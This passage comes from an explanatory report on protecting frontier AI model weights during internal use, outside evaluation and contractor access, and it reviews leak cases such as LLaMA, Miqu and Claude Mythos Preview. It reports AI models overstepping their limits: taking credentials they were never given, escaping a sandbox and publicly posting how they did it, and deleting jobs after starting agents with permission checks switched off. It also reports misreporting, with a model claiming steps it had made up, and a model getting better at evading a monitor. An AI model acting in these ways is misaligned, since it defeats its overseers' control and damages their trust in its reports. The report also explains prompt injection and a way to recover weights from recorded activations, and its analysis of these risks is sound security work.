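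Research gives developers the strongest incentive to use unreleased models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. The company that automates their work first can therefore pull further ahead of its rivals. This adds to the reasons AI Frontiers gave for keeping such models internal.

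At first only a small testing group had Claude Mythos Preview. From 24 February 2026 Anthropic's staff could run it in tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and some outside pilot users also received early versions. By April Anthropic described the model as "used heavily" within the company for coding, generating data and other work by agents.

Companies' own figures suggest that AI models now write much of their code. Stix and colleagues noted that Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher share.

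The number of AI agents a company runs internally is a useful measure of its exposure to theft, because every running agent needs some permissions on some machine. The share of code written by agents is a poor measure because it does not show what those agents could access. In September 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents running at a time on one internal platform. If each worked for an hour before another replaced it, the platform would run 720,000 sessions a day.

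### Request, administrator and weight access

Request access lets an employee send text to the model and read its answers. Administrator access gives control of the computers that run the model, including the ability to install software, restart jobs and change settings. Weight access allows someone to read the file that contains the model's weights. A company may give thousands of people request access but only a few dozen weight access.

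| Permission | Who needs it | What a dishonest holder could do with it | How it could lead further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request access | Most staff and most agents | Misuse the model, or save its answers to train another | An agent that handles the requests may hold credentials for other systems |
| Administrator access | Engineers who run the computers, and some agents | Stop jobs, or switch off filters and logging | The machine decrypts the weights to run the model, so someone who controls its software may be able to read them |
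| Weight access | A few engineers and researchers | Copy the model | A copy elsewhere answers unlimited requests without filters |

Separating request access from access to the weights can work. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could send it requests for about two weeks, according to rud.is, but never reached the weights.

An employee with request access could still use the model's answers for distillation. Anthropic's rough threshold for a successful distillation attack is 10,000 transcripts. At 10,000 tokens each, they would take up about 400 megabytes, a five-thousandth of the size of a trillion-weight model. Under an egress cap of 0.11 megabits per second, copying out the weights would take years, but copying out the transcripts would take about eight hours. Egress limits designed for weights therefore do little to stop an employee from collecting answers,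 so the developer also has to monitor what its staff ask the model.

An intruder who starts with an ordinary login has to move from one machine or account to another to reach a model's weights. Security engineers call this lateral movement. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls that cover every stage from first entry to the removal of the weights. One of them, allowlisting, lets only approved programs run on employees' computers, so an intruder with a stolen password cannot simply install the tools for the next step.

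Administrator access is the hardest of the three permissions to restrict. Software enforces the rule that two people must approve any copying of weights, so an administrator who can change that software without anyone else's approval can remove the rule. RAND's requirement that a second person approve changes to sensitive code prevents this.

### What a 24-hour review caught and missed

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. With Mythos Preview, the company first blocked agentic tools from using the model for a day. Specialists in security, interpretability and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff and tested a copy they had altered internally to make it less likely to recognise a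 test. They also pressed the model to steal its own weights and the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

This test examined the model's behaviour. The early version refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, which is reassuring about the model. But the test did little to check protection against theft, such as whether a person with the right login could have copied the weights. METR pointed out that holding a model back from staff does not protect its weights either.

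The reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. But they noticed that the early version was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had made up.

The worst behaviour appeared only later, in everyday use that Anthropic was monitoring. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In several cases the model searched its computer for credentials and found working ones that staff had deliberately not given it, for messaging services, the company's source code repository and the Anthropic API. In another case it published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes.

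In one incident, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a restricted test computer and message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services, and sent the message. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic stressed that the test computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and that the model had shown no ability to reach the weights or any internal systems.

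Anthropic gave several reasons why the review had missed so much. Its automated tests struggle to imitate very long tasks, and the worst failures are so rare that finding them takes many transcripts. A small testing group produces less varied situations than a whole company, and the one-day limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Anthropic intends to repeat the review for future models, rehearsing on earlier versions and running more tests inside the tools that staff use.

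The credential incidents are the most relevant to theft. An AI agent could reach working credentials it should not have had, and an intruder who controlled that agent could have used them too. Anthropic considers the final version of the model much better behaved, but retraining a model does not remove stray credentials from a computer.

### Agents as a way in

An agent that asks permission for every step saves its user little time, so developers have gradually let agents do more unsupervised. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access, which is close to an administrator's, was routine.

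Anthropic separates the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do, and says better safeguards and training have steadily lowered the likelihood. But if each agent becomes ten times less likely to fail while the company runs ten times as many, the number of failures stays the same, and each can do more damage because the agents have more access.

An outsider without a login may be able to steer an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or the documentation of a free program. If the model follows the instructions, the attacker acts with the agent's permissions. Getting the same permissions without prompt injection might require stealing an employee's password and hardware key.

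There is some evidence that hijacking AI agents is difficult. According to rud.is, Anthropic argued in its August risk report that criminals already have a strong motive to hijack agents in bulk, because doing so would give them free use of expensive models, yet no large operation of this kind is known to have succeeded. Anthropic made the argument about biological weapons, but it applies to model theft too. It is weaker evidence that a patient attack on one company would be difficult, because an intelligence service would keep such an attack secret.

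If an AI agent has wider permissions than the employee instructing it, the employee can use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. A developer can prevent this by giving each agent no more access than the person who started it and by logging the agent's actions under that person's name.

Anthropic lacked such a record when an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs, according to rud.is. An employee whose use of AI the company was not logging had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, that agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted the jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Staff discovered the accident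 because the jobs had disappeared, a sign that would have been absent if the agent had copied a file instead.

Isolation can also fail at the boundary of a test environment. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet during the tests, but they got out through flaws in shared infrastructure, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic traced three incidents of its own to a misconfigured test environment that an outside company had supplied.

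### Dishonest staff

Internal models make a malicious employee more dangerous because they are both powerful tools for doing harm and valuable things to steal or sabotage, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The paper, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that developers assess insiders by means, motive and opportunity.

The means for misuse depend on how much the internal model adds to what the public can already use, and on how easily staff can get around its refusals. Some employees have versions without refusals. Security vetting and records of past violations can give a developer evidence about motive. Opportunity depends on how many people have each level of access, how their activity is logged, and how well the developer defends against outsiders who trick or pressure staff into helping them.

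The risk of insider theft grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to steal from the company in a given year. The chance that at least one person tries is 0.2% among 20 people with weight access and about 26% among 3,000 people with request access. The rate is invented, but at any low rate a small group is much safer to trust than a large one. A developer that gives most of its staff an unreleased model therefore depends heavily on preventing them from turning request access into anything more.

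As quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Anthropic's safety policy left sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state out of scope. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service would therefore fall outside the company's promises, although such a person would have more use for an unreleased model than most thieves. The company does recognise that its own staff could cause harm. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself".

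Delaney and colleagues thought that outsiders would probably find a model in internal use no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. This fits the fact that more sites hold a released model's weights. Their comparison excludes outsiders with an accomplice on the staff, whom they treat as part of the insider threat.

Insider risks continue after a model's release because staff and agents keep their permissions. Delaney and colleagues count a released model as an internal risk when employees use it with fewer filters or greater capabilities than customers get. Insiders can also steal a model in much the same ways before and after launch.

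### Proposed limits and what they cost

Stix and colleagues recommended that companies set tiers of access according to need and possibly security clearance. A dedicated team would manage internal deployment, and a separate board would oversee its decisions. They took the idea partly from the rules for dangerous pathogens and new chemicals, which restrict who may handle a substance inside the organisation that makes it. METR made a similar comparison in January 2025, noting that society requires researchers who study dangerous pathogens to take strong security measures long before they have a product.

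METR recommended that developers test models for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, and Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview moved towards this. METR also recommended securing existing weights before developing stronger models, but developers have continued to train stronger models while their security stayed at or just below SL3.

METR also asked companies to publish how they decide to develop and use such models, and to protect whistleblowers better. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to give cleared staff and government agencies a system card before deploying a model internally. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on the day of the limited release, six weeks after staff began using the model.

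Delaney and colleagues proposed that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use is safe. They designed the report to meet requirements in California, New York and the European Union. Details about insiders, such as access counts, would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published list of safeguards could help a malicious employee get past them.

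Tight limits also slow safety work, and the Mythos Preview review is good evidence of this. Anthropic found a tension between limiting the model to a few testers and observing it in enough different situations. If a failure occurs once in a million sessions, 20 testers each running 50 sessions a day would see it about once in 1,000 days. At 720,000 sessions a day, it would appear about every day and a half. Wide internal use finds rare faults quickly, but those faults then occur on the company's own systems.

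How much a limit disrupts work depends on which permission it restricts. Restricting request access takes the model away from both testers and programmers. Restricting weight access affects far fewer people, mainly researchers who study a model's internals. Taking unneeded credentials away from agents causes a level of disruption between these two, because the failures that Anthropic missed occurred in long sessions on connected computers, and a test that removes every connection may miss them again.

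The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so requiring a person to approve every action by an agent would slow the company's work considerably. Requests to copy weights should be much rarer, so requiring a second approval for each one would add little delay.

Loose limits can also delay testing. Anthropic stopped some of its testing after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI paused some of its internal work, because their models had reached systems they were not meant to reach. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned changes to containment and monitoring, wrote new rules for outside testers and reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

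## Giving outside evaluators access before release

Governments, nonprofits and specialist companies test developers' models before launch, and most of their testers work in their organization's offices on its computers. A thief who cannot break into the developer may find it easier to break into one of these organizations.

### Who tests, and what they look for

Evaluators want access before release because the developer can still act on a bad result by adding filters, training the model further or postponing the launch. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) distinguishes between tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, tests for bad behaviour, such as lying, and reviews of a company's safety procedures. Governments also want early warning of abilities that criminals and hostile states may soon be able to buy.

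The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test OpenAI's models under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary. BrainAI Pro's summary of that announcement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), reports that AISI had attacked the biological safeguards of two OpenAI products every week since May, with access to non-public tools. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Public accounts describe what the two institutes tested but give little detail on how they had to protect their access.

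METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete without help, and studies whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies that build them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the report.

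OpenAI has published parts of its testing contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications in advance. By default, OpenAI gives them a model intended for the public, with deeper access when a test requires it. The contracts require testers to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information, but the published clauses set no technical standard, such as encryption or an egress limit. OpenAI says separately that sensitive access requires strict security measures.

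### Five forms of access

The table lists the forms of access roughly in order of how much they expose.

| Form of access | What a test can show | What a breach of the evaluator gives a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | What customers could do with the model, and how well its safeguards hold | Temporary use of the model with its safeguards, and saved answers |
| API to an unsafeguarded version | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Temporary use without refusals, and saved answers to dangerous questions |
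| Reasoning or internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) | Whether the model hides abilities or notices that it is being tested | Good material for distillation, and possibly parts of the weights |
| Work on the developer's premises | How the developer trains, monitors and uses the model | Little from the evaluator's own network, but a dishonest evaluator could reveal code, results and plans |
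| A copy of the weights held elsewhere | Anything, including how easily retraining removes the safeguards | The whole model, permanently |

With an ordinary API, an evaluator cannot always tell whether a model is unable to do something or refusing to do it. OpenAI therefore gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without safeguards. It also asked a panel of biologists to try their own scenarios on a version without safeguards and judge how much it would help a novice. The biologists' saved conversations would fit on a memory stick and would be worth stealing even after their accounts had closed.

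Reading the model's reasoning lets evaluators catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. But distillers also go to great lengths to extract Claude's full reasoning. An evaluator that tests models for several companies may hold reasoning from all of them, so one break-in could expose several developers.

Activations take up much more space than text. Suppose a trillion-weight model has 100 layers, and each layer computes 10,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, recording the activations for a million tokens would take 2 terabytes, as much as the weights.

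Recordings can also reveal weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a new list *y* = *Wx*. Someone who records enough pairs of *x* and *y* can arrange them as the columns of two tables, *X* and *Y*, and calculate the weights:

*W* = *Y* × *X*⁻¹

If each input and output list has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 independent input-output pairs are enough to recover 100 million weights. The recorded pairs contain 200 million numbers, so at the same precision they take up twice as much space as the weights, and an egress limit designed for weights would also slow this attack. A developer can prevent the attack by recording only the inputs or only the outputs of each multiplication, or by giving the evaluator only the result of an agreed calculation.

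Evaluators who work at the developer's office can examine much more without moving data to a second network. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that this allows deeper access under stronger security. It also warns that attackers who compromise an evaluator's access could steal weights, remove safety controls or insert backdoors (hidden ways in). Working on site offers more protection from hackers than its place in the table suggests, but it doesn't stop a spy who has recruited the evaluator.

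Giving an evaluator a copy of the weights adds another place they could be stolen from. In the earlier example, a developer kept the weights in five places, each with a 1% chance of theft, for a total chance of 4.9%. Adding a sixth copy at an equally secure evaluator raises the total to 5.9%. If the evaluator's chance of theft is 10%, the total rises to 14.4%.

A developer can often avoid this by doing the risky experiment itself. OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors reviewed the method and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments. This kept the unreleased weights at OpenAI, but the assessors had to trust that the company had reported its results accurately.

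### Protecting the test itself

Two evaluators lost control of tests in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that AISI had told agents to attack three simulated networks, with the models' cyber filters off and internet access to download tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside network providers. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

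The second incident was at Irregular, where a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. A model then broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

OpenAI did not report any theft of its models in either case. But a thief with three days on a machine that held a trillion-weight model could copy all of it over a connection of about 62 megabits per second.

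In a safer test, the evaluator uses dedicated machines and runs each developer's models separately, so that one developer's agent cannot pick up credentials left by another's. Staff download the necessary tools in advance and disconnect the machines from the internet. Disconnecting them makes the test somewhat less realistic, because AISI had allowed internet access to bring the agents' conditions closer to those of a human attacker.

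Next, each tester gets an account that works for one model, on an approved device, and only until the test ends. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes a similar system. Staff log in with a method that resists stolen passwords, METR's software checks permission for every request, and only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. The contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview in April could use it for about two weeks. If the key had expired daily, they would have had access for at most a day, unless they could also obtain the next key.

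Developers can also cap each account's token use. Anthropic's rough threshold for a successful distillation attack is 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. An account limited to 5 million tokens a day for ten days could supply only half of that. Long agent tests may need much higher limits, which would give less protection against distillation.

Logs help the developer or evaluator notice a stolen account. METR sends most of its logs to a central system that checks for signs of intrusion and escalates any alert left unresolved after 12 hours. Developers' own logs can expose test questions that evaluators want to keep secret. OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention", which normally means that it does not store their requests. This protects the questions but leaves OpenAI with less evidence if someone else uses the account. OpenAI could still record when requests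 arrived, where they came from and how many tokens they used.

METR also tries to hide which models it has. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, even with colleagues who know its identity, and METR warns them that calendar entries on meeting-room screens and bets on public prediction markets could reveal the model. These rules protect against thieves who do not yet know that a model exists. An outside auditor has certified METR's controls, but the SOC 2 Type I certificate covers only their design at one point in time and does not show whether they would stop a state attacker.

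On 7 August OpenAI said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work, but it did not publish them. The controls it announced for its own work on Astra included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, encryption and extra monitoring. On 4 August it had said it was reviewing how outside tests handle isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. The recommendations probably include similar measures, but evaluators don't have to follow them unless their contracts require it.

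Secure hardware could allow a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. With a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip, the test would work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the test program and agree on exactly what it may output.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the test questions.
3. The chip produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded. Both sides check it before sending their decryption keys to the protected part.
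4. The program runs the model on the questions and returns only the agreed output, such as a score.
5. The chip erases the keys and the decrypted data.

The evaluator never holds the weights, and the developer cannot train its model on the questions. But a fixed program suits a list of questions better than an open-ended search for bad behaviour, in which evaluators change their approach as they read the answers. The hardware is also unproven. In its older post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called confidential computing on AI chips "still nascent" and noted that versions for ordinary processors had had security flaws.

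### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Six METR researchers received such access at Anthropic in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they got company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture.

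Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, though it tries to share details after internal approval when the need is strong enough. This is sensible, since an evaluator could memorise an architecture and most tests of a model's behaviour do not require it. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

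OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It brings in METR and Apollo, along with Transluce, which studies AI agents' behaviour, and Goodfire, which will analyse models during training. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "model checkpoints" and source code where an evaluation needs them. Apollo can query the checkpoints but not copy the files, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

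Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept the September promise.

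Some of these limits protect secrecy more than they protect weights. Slack messages can contain passwords and plans, so there is a security reason to restrict them, but Anthropic judged it could give METR internal tools comparable to its own staff's. Restricting conversations does even less to prevent weight theft, since the weights are far too large to pass on in an interview.

The companies also fear that evaluators will carry ideas to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the companies were discussing whether to have employees watch embedded teams and whether to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban would have to apply to individuals, not whole organisations. OpenAI's protocols also include a secure on-site environment and cool-off periods.

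On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. The same day, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. The two reports are compatible because an evaluator can study a model's behaviour and the company's safeguards without permission to copy weights. But the lower a company's security, the more it depends on everyone inside its network, including outside evaluators.

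### What evaluators may publish

Secrecy protects an unreleased model, but it can also keep the public from learning how dangerous the model is. In 2025, METR argued for earlier testing and compared the problem to software flaws, which researchers often report privately and publish after they are fixed. A developer could likewise delay publishing a dangerous finding without suppressing it.

OpenAI's contracts keep results from an unreleased model confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication, and the restriction eases once the public can use the model. If OpenAI never releases the model, as may happen with GPT-6.1 Astra, the restriction never eases in this way. Another published clause ends most confidentiality duties after two years but keeps them for trade secrets.

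Charnock and colleagues recommended that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Recent models have stayed unreleased for one to four months, so many of these reports would appear after the models they discuss had been released. The delay would make the reports less likely to alert thieves, but they would come too late to affect the public debate about whether to release the models. Evaluators would still need a way to raise urgent concerns privately, which the paper also recommends.

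The companies and evaluators have argued mostly about trade secrets. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' anonymous sources. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions and that established evaluators control their own conclusions, though it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, Anthropic may redact a few categories of information fixed in advance but may not veto a report, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

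Deep access can reveal things that API tests cannot. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

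Rules about sensitive information can also discourage employees from talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on handling such information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The public evidence does not show who is right. Enforcing such rules can make other staff afraid to speak even when the company has legitimate reasons to do so.

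In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders asked for evaluators to be more independent, keeping full editorial control and having no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, Faculty, is part of the consultancy Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic.

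The assessments OpenAI announced cover the model's behaviour and the company's ability to monitor it, but not how well the company protects its weights from theft. An evaluator could publish an overall security level without naming the weak points. This would give the public better evidence than the anonymous sources behind the SL3 report, while giving thieves little help.

### The added risk beside internal use

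Six embedded evaluators add little to the risk of theft that thousands of employees already pose. In the earlier example, each person had a one in 10,000 chance of trying to steal from the company in a year. With 3,000 employees, the chance that at least one would try was about 25.9%. Six evaluators at the same rate raise it by less than 0.05 percentage points. Even if spies targeted evaluators and made each one ten times as likely to attempt a theft, the increase would be about 0.4 points.

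The comparison is different if evaluators are allowed to copy weights. Among 20 people with weight access, the chance was 0.2%, and adding six evaluators would raise it to 0.26%, a 30% increase. Evaluators rarely need this permission, and a developer that grants it should expect them to follow the same rules as its own researchers.

Remote evaluators are harder to compare with staff because each has its own network, which the developer doesn't control. Ten remote evaluators might employ fewer people than one of the developer's departments and still give a thief ten more networks to attack. The damage from a break-in depends on what the evaluator has been given. If the evaluator can only send requests to the model, a thief could do about as much harm as a dishonest employee with the same permission.

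No theft of weights through an evaluator is publicly known, and the best-known recent leak of access to an unreleased model came through contractors. This is weak evidence that evaluator access is safe, because few organisations have had deep access, the embedded programmes are only weeks old, and a state would keep a successful theft quiet. The July incidents are better evidence about the evaluators' security. At both organisations, models reached outside systems that their testers had not meant them to access, and AISI took up to three days to detect this.

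Evaluators can also find weaknesses that thieves might use. METR reported in a March 2026 post that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In the example above, six evaluators who are each ten times as likely as an employee to attempt a theft would offset the risk they add if their findings made employees about 2% less likely to try, or stopped about 2% of the attempts.

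## Leaks through contractors, business customers and research partners

Outsiders besides evaluators use a model before its public release. Contractors rate its answers, business customers try it early, and academic researchers sometimes receive the model files. Most of the well-documented leaks of AI models came through people like these, who had permission to use something and then passed it on or used more than they were allowed.

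### Weights, access and knowledge

A leak can give outsiders a model's weights, working access to the model, or knowledge about it. The developer can't take back leaked weights. Working access usually means a login or an API key, which is a long password that a program sends with each request. This access lasts until the developer revokes it, but the intruder keeps any answers already saved. Knowledge includes the model's existence, name, abilities and network address. It doesn't let anyone use the model, but a thief who has it knows what to look for and where.

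| Case | What escaped | How it got out |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Meta gave the files to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Weights, in compressed form | An employee of an early customer of Mistral posted them, according to the company |
| Mythos Preview's existence, early 2026 | Knowledge | Anthropic left details in a database that the public could read |
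| Mercor breach, 2026 | Knowledge, reportedly including how Anthropic names its models | Hackers broke into a company that recruits contractors for AI developers |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access | Contractors at a vendor obtained a key |
| Missing filters at Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026 | Access without a safeguard | About 50,000 contractors used a route that skipped the biological filters |
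| METR's key, reported September 2026 | Access | Attackers stole the key from an evaluator |

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models, in February 2023. Researchers applied for access, and Meta sent the files to those it approved under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models.

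Nobody had to detect this leak, because the leaker published the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the leaker had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to remove. The largest model's 65 billion weights take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in about three hours. Meta never publicly named the leaker.

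The leak did Meta little lasting harm. LLaMA was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, and VentureBeat notes that Meta made the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, widely available in July. Meta still promised to limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to people whose jobs required it. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that it gave the weights of its unreleased models to nobody outside the company except Microsoft. It said other outsiders used its most capable models through an API, so they could not leak the weights.

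A Mistral model leaked in a similar way in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through an API. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was his company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said that the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked, and that it was an old model Mistral had built from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers.

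Mensch did not ask for the files to be removed and suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. The company didn't name the customer or explain the watermark, so outsiders can't verify his claim that it identified the source. His account is believable, since he had little to gain from admitting that a customer had leaked a model. Miqu had 70 billion weights, which take up about 44 gigabytes at five bits each, small enough for a memory card. An egress limit on Mistral's network would not have prevented the leak, because the customer already had the file.

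### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Information leaked twice before unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune learned that the model existed from a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Separately, hackers broke into Mercor, which recruits people to rate AI models' answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group Lapsus$ got in through LiteLLM, a free program for sending requests to different AI models, which another group, TeamPCP, had already compromised. The hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information.

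On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for unreleased models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that they guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic used for its other models. They reportedly knew that format from the data stolen from Mercor. The address alone was not enough, so the group also used the access of one person among them who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

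The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use the model. Its members described themselves as curious and reportedly avoided hacking tasks, asking the model for simple things such as websites so that Anthropic would not notice them. This part of their story is harder to confirm, because people who had used the model to attack someone would have had good reason to say the same.

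Anthropic confirmed much less at the time, saying that it was investigating a report of access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the access had spread to its own systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that a small number of third-party vendors help Anthropic develop its models. The vendor's name was not yet public when Jungco (2026) collected the early reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Data stolen from Mercor reportedly helped the group guess the address, but this does not mean the contractor worked for Mercor.

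Anthropic gave more details in its August Risk Report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises. In April, an outside tip led the company to a few people working for vendors that label its training data. They had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data or breached the company's core networks.

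The two accounts very probably describe the same incident, although The Next Web's summary of the Risk Report does not mention Discord or Bloomberg. Both involve contractors and the same model, and 7 to 21 April is two weeks. They are also technically compatible, because a request to a model needs both an address and a key. On this reading, the members guessed the address and got the key through the flaw.

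Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the contractors were unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and worried most about distillation. Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' conversations, and should be able to tell from them whether anyone was collecting enough answers for distillation. A few people building websites would have needed a long time to reach Anthropic's threshold of 10,000 transcripts by hand, though a program could have collected them in days.

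The incident is poor evidence about whether sharing a model with large companies is safe. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. But the known route was through a vendor that helps Anthropic build its models, and it could have existed even if Anthropic had invited no partners.

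### Eleven months without biological filters

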